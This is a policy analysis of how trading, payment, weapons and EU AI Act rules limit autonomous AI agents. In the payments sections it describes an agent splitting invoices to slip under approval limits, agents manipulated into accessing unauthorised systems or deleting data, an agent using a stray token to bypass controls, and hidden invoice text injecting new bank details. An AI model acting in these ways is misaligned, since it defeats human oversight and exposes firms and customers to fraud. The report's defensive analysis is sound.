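Computers have traded on stock markets without human approval for decades. Regulators in the US and the EU manage the risk by limiting the orders a computer can send, without measuring its agency. These limits are binding, unlike the guidance for power companies. The main international advice on AI agents that move money or deal with customers is that each firm should decide in advance which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. This advice is voluntary.

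### Limits on trading algorithms

EU law uses a yes-or-no test of autonomy to decide which firms must follow its algorithmic trading rules. Under the MiFID II directive, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or size of an order "with limited or no human intervention". A firm that meets this test needs the same basic controls whether its software follows one fixed formula or a trained model chooses every trade.

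| Control | What it does | Where the law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is out of bounds | US Market Access Rule, for brokers; EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, for trading firms |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's unexecuted orders at once | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 |
| Circuit breaker | Halts trading for everyone when prices move too far | Exchange rules approved by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC); MiFID II, for EU trading venues |

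The US rule also makes brokers cap the total exposure that orders can build up. The failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why the total matters. On August 1, 2012, its faulty software sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff looking for the fault made it worse by removing new software from the servers where it was working, and a kill switch would have helped only once somebody decided to use it.

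The EU regulation contains a rule similar to Osogami's autonomy limit. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a number of runs chosen by the firm, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. Counting is easier for a trading strategy than for an AI agent, because one run of the strategy is much like the next.

The same regulation requires human approval only for exceptions. If a pre-trade limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, its risk managers must check the order and a designated person must authorise it. The software handles all other orders alone, since nobody could approve thousands of orders a second. People decide in advance how to treat those orders by setting the limit, as they do with a protective relay on the grid.

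Circuit breakers protect the market from the combined effect of all its participants' trades, and they need no information about who is selling or why. In the US, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. The two 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Trading halted at the 7 per cent threshold four times in March 2020.

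In July 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised the question of market-wide circuit breakers for AI. Existing breakers stop all traders, including AI, when prices fall far enough. A breaker designed for AI would need a different trigger, perhaps many agents selling the same asset within a minute, and exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. It would help that EU firms already identify the algorithm behind each order, but the identifier does not show whether the algorithm is a simple formula or an AI agent. Halting only the agents could make prices fall faster if they were the main buyers as well as the main sellers.

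An agent that sent a customer's savings to a fraudster would not trigger a circuit breaker, because the transfer would not move any market price. Controls on payments therefore have to apply to each action.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. It published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) in June and the final version on October 15. The document lists 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms, on matters from the duties of a firm's board to the choice of suppliers.

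Under the draft's tenth practice, the right kind of human oversight depends on how important a use of AI is to the firm and on its risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The practice has no scale for autonomy, so two banks could judge the same agent differently and both be following the advice.

The draft suggested that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. For a chatbot that answers routine questions, a person might step in only when a customer becomes frustrated. For very autonomous systems such as agents, the draft did not treat approval of every decision as the norm, and described people setting the boundaries and deciding how much autonomy to allow.

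Its advice on payments was more specific:

- A person, or two people, should approve transactions above a certain value.
- The agent should have no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment.
- The firm should keep a record of the agent's transactions.

The draft suggested these as options and let each firm set the value. The second is much stricter than the first, because an agent without access to the payment system can only propose payments, however small. This puts it at the OECD's lowest degree of action autonomy.

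The final guidance goes further on agents, recommending that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval and that they supervise higher-risk uses more intensively, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The draft had already recommended approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original task, so the change seems mainly a matter of emphasis. The FSB attributed the change to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks of agents. The industry association GFMA (2026) had told the FSB in July that agentic AI was further expanding the ways its members use AI.

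A risk-based trigger restricts particular actions, while Chan and colleagues' threshold of agency shuts out the whole agent. Under a risk-based trigger, the same agent can pay an electricity bill without approval but has to ask before paying an unknown company, so the bank does not need to give it an overall score.

The FSB also dropped a draft suggestion that firms with many agents adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final guidance, it instead asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, Reuters reports.

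The correction matters especially for approval limits. An employee who may spend up to £5,000 usually understands why the limit exists and knows that evading it could get them fired, but an agent told to pay every invoice on time might treat the limit as an obstacle to work around. An agent can also make thousands of payments in a morning, while an employee makes perhaps a few dozen a day. Some personnel controls still make sense for agents, such as giving each one its own identity and only the permissions it needs. The draft recommended both separately.

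*12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) includes a case study of a large life insurance company that tested its AI agents before using them. The company found that someone could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems they had no authority to access. One agent tried to delete data files. Reuters reports that incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had already worried policymakers.

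The FSB's decisions do not bind anyone or create legal rights, and DIGIT describes the final practices as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size and risks. A bank that let an agent make payments of any size without approval would not break any FSB rule, though it might well break a national one. National supervisors could still use the practices as a checklist when they question a bank about its agents.

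### Access and responsibility

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, focuses more on what an agent can access. In December 2026 it called on firms to strengthen governance, control access to their systems and monitor how their AI operates, according to EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026). Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Swiss banks and insurers face increasing cyberattacks by AI systems.

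Approval triggers depend on access control, because an agent that finds a stray password or token, as one did at PocketOS, can bypass them. A bank should therefore restrict an agent's access before relying on any trigger.

FINMA is also concerned that AI systems could miss money laundering. No approval trigger would help with that, because when a screening agent overlooks a suspicious transaction, it proposes no action for a human to approve. The bank would have to check a sample of the transactions that the agent let through.

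UK regulators said in a joint statement on October 30, 2026, that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the firm that deploys it. A British bank therefore could not reduce its responsibility by arguing that its agent had acted alone, as is already the case for defendants in California. Under the FSB's draft, the firm and the individuals in charge likewise stay accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

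The UK position gives firms a reason to choose sensible approval triggers, because they will bear the losses from bad ones, but it does not specify where to set them. A firm might also blame the clerk who clicked "approve", even if the clerk had ten seconds and no useful information.

### A payment agent with three triggers

Consider an invented manufacturer whose agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The company's payment service, which runs outside the agent, holds a payment and asks a person in three situations:

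1. **Amount.** The payment is above £5,000.
2. **New payee.** The company has never paid this bank account before.
3. **Daily total.** The payment would take the day's unapproved payments above £20,000.

Payments that a person has approved do not count towards the daily total. One day might go as follows:

| Payment | Amount | Bank account | Day's unapproved total if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
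| 1 | £3,200 | Known | £3,200 | Paid |
| 2 | £7,500 | Known | £10,700 | Held: amount |
| 3 | £400 | New | £3,600 | Held: new payee |
| 4 | £4,800 | Known | £8,000 | Paid |
| 5 | £4,900 | Known | £12,900 | Paid |
| 6 | £4,700 | Known | £17,600 | Paid |
| 7 | £3,000 | Known | £20,600 | Held: daily total |

Payment 3 is the smallest of the seven and may be the most dangerous. In a common fraud, a criminal sends a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name but with a different account number. The trigger has to check the account number because the name will look familiar. An agent is also exposed to invoices with hidden text that instructs it to update the supplier's bank details.

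Human approval suits payments better than trading because most invoices can wait an hour. Approval has to come before the payment is sent, because many bank transfers now arrive within seconds and a fraudster can move the money on before anyone notices.

The triggers don't depend on how capable or agentic the agent is. The same three questions apply to a better model or a simple script. This is a great advantage for a regulator, because an inspector can test the payment service with a few sample payments without examining the model.

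### How splitting defeats a limit on each payment

If the company had only the first trigger, an agent could send £60,000 to a known account without human approval by making 12 payments of exactly £5,000. This is possible because the trigger limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments.

An agent could split an invoice without being malicious. If its goal is to settle invoices quickly, and payments under £5,000 go through at once while larger ones wait for human approval, splitting an invoice is an effective way to reach that goal. The FSB warns about this kind of unexpected interpretation. An agent that learns from its past results could start splitting invoices without being instructed to.

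Banks already face this problem with human customers. In the US they have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some people deposit $9,000 at a time to avoid the report. Banks must therefore add up the cash transactions that they know belong to the same person on the same day, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. Only the adding-up rule carries over to AI agents, because the threat of prison doesn't deter them.

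With the daily total in place, the agent can make four payments of £5,000, and the payment service holds the fifth. That limits the damage but does not end it, because the agent can send another £20,000 the next day and the last £20,000 the day after. If the agent makes no other payments, the most it can send without approval is

L = D × n

where D is the daily total and n is the number of days before somebody checks the accounts. With a check every five days, L is £100,000. A company that can afford to lose only £40,000 has to lower the daily total to £8,000 or check every two days. A monthly total for each payee would catch slow splitting sooner.

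Small details of the software can also let large sums through:

- If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send £20,000 just before and £20,000 just after. A total over the past 24 hours closes this gap.
- If each agent has its own total, five agents can send £100,000 in a day. The total should belong to the company's bank account.
- If ten requests for £5,000 arrive at the same moment, the service may check each one against a total of zero and pay out £50,000. It has to add each payment to the total before it checks the next.
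- If a person approves a first payment of £10 to a new account, later payments of £5,000 to that account meet no trigger except the daily total. A lower limit during a payee's first month would help.

Each extra trigger for approval also holds up legitimate payments. A company that pays £200,000 of ordinary invoices a day would reach a £20,000 total by mid-morning, and its staff would then have to approve every payment after that. They might soon approve payments without checking them, which leads to the main objection to requiring human approval.

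### Whether human approval is a real check

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the FSB objected that human approval is a weak safeguard. The high approval rate among Claude Code's users also suggests this, as do older experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on simulated flight tasks in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. When it failed to do so, they noticed only 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students who monitored the instruments without an aid. Approval triggers carry a similar risk, because staff may assume that a payment is safe if no trigger has stopped it.

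Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent. These radiologists were doing the central task of their profession, so a clerk approving invoices at the end of the day would probably do no better, although the exact figures can't be assumed to apply to payments.

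Rarity makes the problem worse. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In most companies, fraudulent payments are much rarer than one in a hundred.

A trading error at Citigroup, which involved no AI, shows how human confirmation can fail. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's system showed a pop-up with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. This request for confirmation stopped none of the order. Automatic limits that nobody could dismiss blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion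 went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

The evidence counts heavily against requiring human approval for everything, but it does not justify giving up on approval. Suppose a company makes 2,000 payments a week, one of them fraudulent, and staff review them all. Now suppose that triggers instead select 100 payments for review, and that these include the fraudulent one 80 per cent of the time. On average, one reviewed payment in 125 is then fraudulent, rather than one in 2,000, and staff have 20 times as long to spend on each. However, one fraud in five never reaches a person.

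One in 125 is still rare enough for people to miss a lot. Airports have the same problem with baggage, and many insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. A company could similarly add ten simulated fraudulent payments to the 100 under review. About a tenth of the payments would then be bad, and the company could measure how many of the fakes its reviewers catch. The FSB's draft recommended looking for staff who approve everything without changes. This test is weaker because a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is good.

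The design of the request also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when the software forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before they saw the suggestion. Participants liked these designs less. For payments, the reviewer might have to look up the supplier's account number and type it in, instead of clicking a button beside the number the agent supplied. This would take about a minute per payment, which is feasible for 100 payments a week but not for 2,000.

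Requiring a second person to approve a payment adds less protection than it appears to. If two reviewers each catch half of all bad payments and work independently, together they catch 75 per cent. But a reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved a payment is likely to look less closely, and if the second always follows the first, together they still catch only 50 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision.

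AI may take over some of the checking. The FSB based its draft advice on oversight partly on the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. In Anthropic's comparison, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. An AI reviewer could sensibly add requests for human approval, but letting it answer them would be risky. The reviewer reads the same invoices as the payment agent, so deceptive text in an invoice may fool both, especially if they run on the same model.

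The daily total does not depend on anyone's attention, so companies should make it a fixed limit when nobody can review payments properly. A regulator could tie the limit to the share of planted payments that reviewers catch. If they caught nine in ten, the company could raise the limit, and if they caught only three in ten, it would have to lower it.

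## Defence: human judgement over autonomous weapons

Chan and colleagues included the military among the sectors they wanted to close to highly agentic systems. The US armed forces have had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012, under Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The directive categorises weapons by who selects their targets and requires three senior officials to approve some of them. But it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the policy was revised in January 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023).

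No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On November 21, 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend up to two years developing rules for them, but did not decide whether the rules will be binding.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, has three main definitions:

- An **autonomous weapon**, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
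- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon** does the same, but an operator can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon** is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the missile by itself, as long as a person decides what to attack. A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks. All tanks of a certain model form a class, not a specific group, so a weapon that searches for that model is autonomous.

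The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. So a crude weapon that homes in on any radar signal is autonomous, while a missile with excellent image recognition is semi-autonomous if an operator picks its target.

The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, "cyberspace capabilities" or mines, even though a mine explodes without anyone selecting the victim. An AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself would therefore need no approval under the directive, even if one of those networks controlled a power station.

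### What counts as appropriate judgement

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires every weapon it covers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It sets no scale for these levels. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a "flexible term", because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

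A commander can exercise judgement without controlling a weapon manually, by deciding when, where and why to use it and then leaving it to find its targets. Engineers do much the same when they choose a protective relay's settings in advance. But a relay measures a current, which is simple to interpret, whereas a weapon may have to distinguish a tank from a tractor under camouflage netting.

The directive contains something close to an autonomy limit. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. Hours and square kilometres are easier to define than Osogami's actions, and testers can check them on a firing range. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a whole province could still comply.

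It also tells officials to work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions. These would limit how often a weapon fails, but a very independent weapon could still meet them.

### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering conduct the first review with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Both times, the reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. At the second review, they also require test results from realistic conditions and a demonstration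 that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel
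- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link

If a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over the horizon 24 kilometres from a warship, the crew has 80 seconds to respond. At 900 metres a second it has 27 seconds, and several missiles may arrive together. The ship's defence system therefore picks out the missiles and fires, while an operator watches and can stop it.

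A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it dives on a target. The table classifies the ship's system and two invented munitions.

| Question | Ship's missile defence | Munition that hunts for any enemy tank | Munition that attacks only a tank column chosen by an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the targets? | The system | The munition | The operator |
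| Category | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes, for defending a crewed ship | No, because it attacks instead of defending | Yes, for semi-autonomous weapons |
| Senior review | Not needed | Needed twice | Not needed |

The tank hunter would still need review if its operator had a button to call off the attack, because supervision exempts only defensive weapons. A munition with both modes would also need review.

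The ship's system is at least as independent as the tank hunter and makes decisions faster, so a single threshold of autonomy could not separate them as the directive does. The exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and what it may hit. Its limits are less clear than the table suggests. The directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to a separate dictionary, so its own text does not settle how to treat a crewed speedboat.

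A reviewed weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Feng and colleagues' certificates have a similar renewal rule, and under both rules somebody has to decide which software updates are substantial.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are, because all the reviewers work for the department seeking the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a congressional report that said no weapon was known to have gone through a review as of 2019. An official asked about this in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required notice of any waiver and, until 2029, a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

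### Pressure to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, which leaves the January 2023 text as the latest available.

In a letter to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing, sped up deployment or limited operators' use of their own judgement. A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly, but it could either tighten or loosen the rules.

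CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon so that the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, counts as a weapon itself. Suppose one AI agent searches drone footage for targets, another assigns a missile to each, and an officer approves 80 strikes in an hour. The officer has 45 seconds per strike and sees only the information the agents select. Under the present definitions, each missile is still semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. The definitions don't distinguish this officer's approval from that of one who studied a single target all morning.

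Some AI companies have set their own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which can include autonomous weapons because US policy doesn't ban them. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response in February and March as unprecedented coercive actions. Anthropic's contract was stricter than the directive, but such a limit lasts only as long as the supplier can keep refusing or the customer has no alternative.

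The Pentagon also wants far more drones. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under a memo of November 30, a commander must be nominated by January 7 and the command is to begin operating on October 1, 2027. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

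Many of these drones will be remotely piloted or unarmed, so they will need no senior review. For those that select their own targets, the review could become a bottleneck, because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials have to approve each new autonomous weapon and each substantial change. The memo describes the command's mission partly as building cheap systems rapidly and in large numbers. Wider exemptions would be the easy way to speed up approval.

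### Why Pentagon advisers rejected levels of autonomy

In July 2012, four months before the first version of the directive, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. The board had reviewed many scales of autonomy, some from Pentagon-funded research, and advised the Pentagon to stop using them.

The Board objected that such scales focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. The scales also imply that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission. A drone may simultaneously fly itself, share decisions about its route with an operator and wait for permission to fire, and this division of work may change once it reaches its target. The Board wanted designers to specify instead which decisions belong to people and which to the computer, at each phase of the mission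 and for everyone from the operator to the commander.

The objection about whole missions applies at least as strongly to AI agents. An agent can have a different level for each type of action, which is why ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4 in the AI Agent Index. Feng and colleagues partly answer the other objection by defining each level by the user's role. But their certificate describes only the agent, and an attentive expert will oversee a Level 4 agent better than a bored trainee will.

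The Board was advising designers, but a regulator also needs a line between what is allowed and what isn't. Directive 3000.09 bases that line on a single function, the selection of targets, regardless of how independently the weapon flies. A regulator could do the same for an agent at an electricity company by looking only at who decides to open a circuit breaker.

### Proposals for binding limits

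Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked governments for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that keeps learning after launch would very likely be one of these. The second is weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

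The ICRC (2026) repeated the second ban in a working paper in August and proposed restricting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. This would exclude bridges and schools, which become military targets only because of how soldiers are using them, and a machine could easily miss the moment when the soldiers leave. The ICRC's 2021 position also called for limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and in what situations, and for people to be able to step in.

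These proposals would probably allow the ship's missile defence and might allow the tank-hunting munition, although tanks have people inside them. They would ban the same munition if it had software for recognising soldiers. This ban would go further than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons aimed at people if they pass a senior review.

The ban on targeting people is easier to apply than the ban on unpredictable weapons, because an inspector can check what the software accepts as a target. But an update could change the accepted targets in minutes. Predictability is a matter of degree, and any threshold would have the same problem as Osogami's safety evidence, because testers can try only a sample of situations and an enemy will look for the others.

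### The UN experts' definition

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a list of elements for a possible agreement. The list includes a definition of these weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war.

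The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" and not on the purpose it was designed for, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained, according to a United Nations transcript. The American definition differs on this point. Suppose a munition could select its own targets, but its owner intends to use it only on targets that an operator has picked. The Pentagon could argue that the munition is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt, whereas it counts as autonomous under the experts' definition.

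A test based on capability is harder to evade by declaring good intentions than the J3016 levels for cars were. But if a software update could give almost any guided missile the ability to choose targets, inspectors would have to decide whether to judge the missile's capability before or after the update.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the report's final text, which lost its references to ethics, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Part of the idea of predictability survived. In den Bosch, presenting the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

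### The case against a treaty

Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing humanitarian law applies in full to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. Turkey likewise said that human judgement and control should not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

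The United States has argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials have also said that the country might have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

Accuracy is a weaker argument against a treaty than jamming, because much of the improvement in accuracy comes from better sensors and guidance, which would also help a weapon whose target a person has chosen. If an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can approve a strike, and a weapon that must wait for approval is useless. The operator could choose a target before launch, but a moving target may be gone by the time the weapon arrives.

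Existing law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine strikes it. Austria's delegate warned that governments would fill such gaps with a "myriad of national approaches" if international law did not. The American standard of "appropriate" judgement is one such approach.

### The Geneva decision

Before the CCW conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The organisers also had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

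ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference promised to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Because the CCW works by consensus, any member can block the accord. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating well before that deadline.

Some observers would prefer to negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters of a ban could then write stricter rules without a Russian or American veto. But Russia, the United States and China joined neither of those treaties, so the countries with the largest stocks of autonomous weapons might well stay outside a new one too.

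### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people need to keep control over the decision to use them. Russia was not part of the statement, which has no means of verification.

The next month Congress added a related policy statement to the annual US defence act. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The statement has no penalty attached. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, did not pass.

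Neither the statement nor the law needs a measure of autonomy, because each requires human approval for one decision that everybody can identify. No country has made that decision since 1945, so the requirement causes little inconvenience.

The harder problem is ensuring that the person sees accurate information before deciding. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. If an AI system produced a more convincing false alarm, a person would still formally make the decision, but the system would largely determine it, especially as a president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

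The joint statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon made a broader promise in its 2022 nuclear policy, which was to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That wording would also cover early warning, where an AI error is more likely to go unnoticed than at the moment of launch.

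## The EU AI Act: limits set by use and by computing power

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a drone system built for an army comes under the Act if a police force also uses it.

For civilian AI, the Act relies mainly on two tests, and neither measures agency. A system is "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, and a model's developer has extra duties if training the model took more than a set amount of computing power. Several provisions mention autonomy, but none bars systems above a given level of autonomy from a sector.

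### Where the Act mentions autonomy

The Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that this definition covers everything from agents that need confirmation for each action to fully autonomous ones. A protective relay that follows a fixed rule written by engineers is not an AI system, even though it acts alone, because it does not infer its outputs.

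Autonomy also matters at three later points:

- Before adding a use to the high-risk list, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it.
- Article 14 makes the human oversight of a high-risk system depend partly on its level of autonomy.
- Annex XIII includes a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding that it poses a systemic risk.

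The Act has no scale for any of these judgements. It also has no separate category for AI agents, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026, but only in a list of codes that testing bodies use to say which technologies they are competent to assess.

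### Uses that count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The table gives examples from Annex III.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas and water | Safety components used to run the supply | Forecasting demand for electricity |
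| Finance | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Judging whether a company is creditworthy |
| Justice | Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law | Removing names from judgments before publication |
| Employment | Screening job applications | Summarising meeting notes |

Some high-risk systems have hardly any autonomy. A court's research assistant only informs a judge, and an AI pressure sensor in a water network only takes readings. An agent that pays a company's invoices without asking anyone and an agent that trades shares are not on the high-risk list.

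Adding human approval does not change a system's status either, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. Systems with a listed purpose are exempt if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, and do not profile people. Human involvement can help to show that the work is minor, but adding an approval step is not enough to get the exemption.

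Changing one setting in an agent's code can move it from the highest autonomy grade to the lowest on Cihon and colleagues' scale. That could change the agent's status under an autonomy threshold, but it normally doesn't change its status under the Act.

The Act does not ban high-risk systems. Its bans, in Article 5, cover particular practices, such as harmful manipulation, regardless of how autonomous the system is.

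### Two agents for one grid operator

Suppose an electricity company runs two agents built on the same model. One drafts monthly reports on power cuts and the other switches equipment on the grid. The reporting agent is not high-risk, because it only supplies information. Whether the switching agent is high-risk depends on why it switches the equipment.

The Act defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under the narrower draft guidelines, an AI system in critical infrastructure qualifies only if it performs a safety function, such as detecting danger or limiting damage. Systems that only improve efficiency do not qualify.

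| Purpose of the agent | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Drafting reports on past power cuts | Not high-risk |
| Warning the control room of a likely power cut, alongside other safeguards | Not high-risk |
| Disconnecting damaged lines to protect people and equipment | High-risk |
| Rerouting power to reduce costs | Unclear |

The last agent could kill someone by reconnecting a line while a crew repairs it, so it seems to meet the second half of the Act's definition. A developer could still cite the draft guidelines and argue that the agent's purpose is to save money. The guidelines, issued in May 2026, were still a draft in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The final version should say clearly that an agent with direct control of dangerous equipment is high-risk whatever its commercial purpose.

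Two of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. The draft classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdowns. A few lines later, it says a system that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not high-risk, because it merely enriches the operator's decision. This comes close to making the classification depend on human involvement after all.

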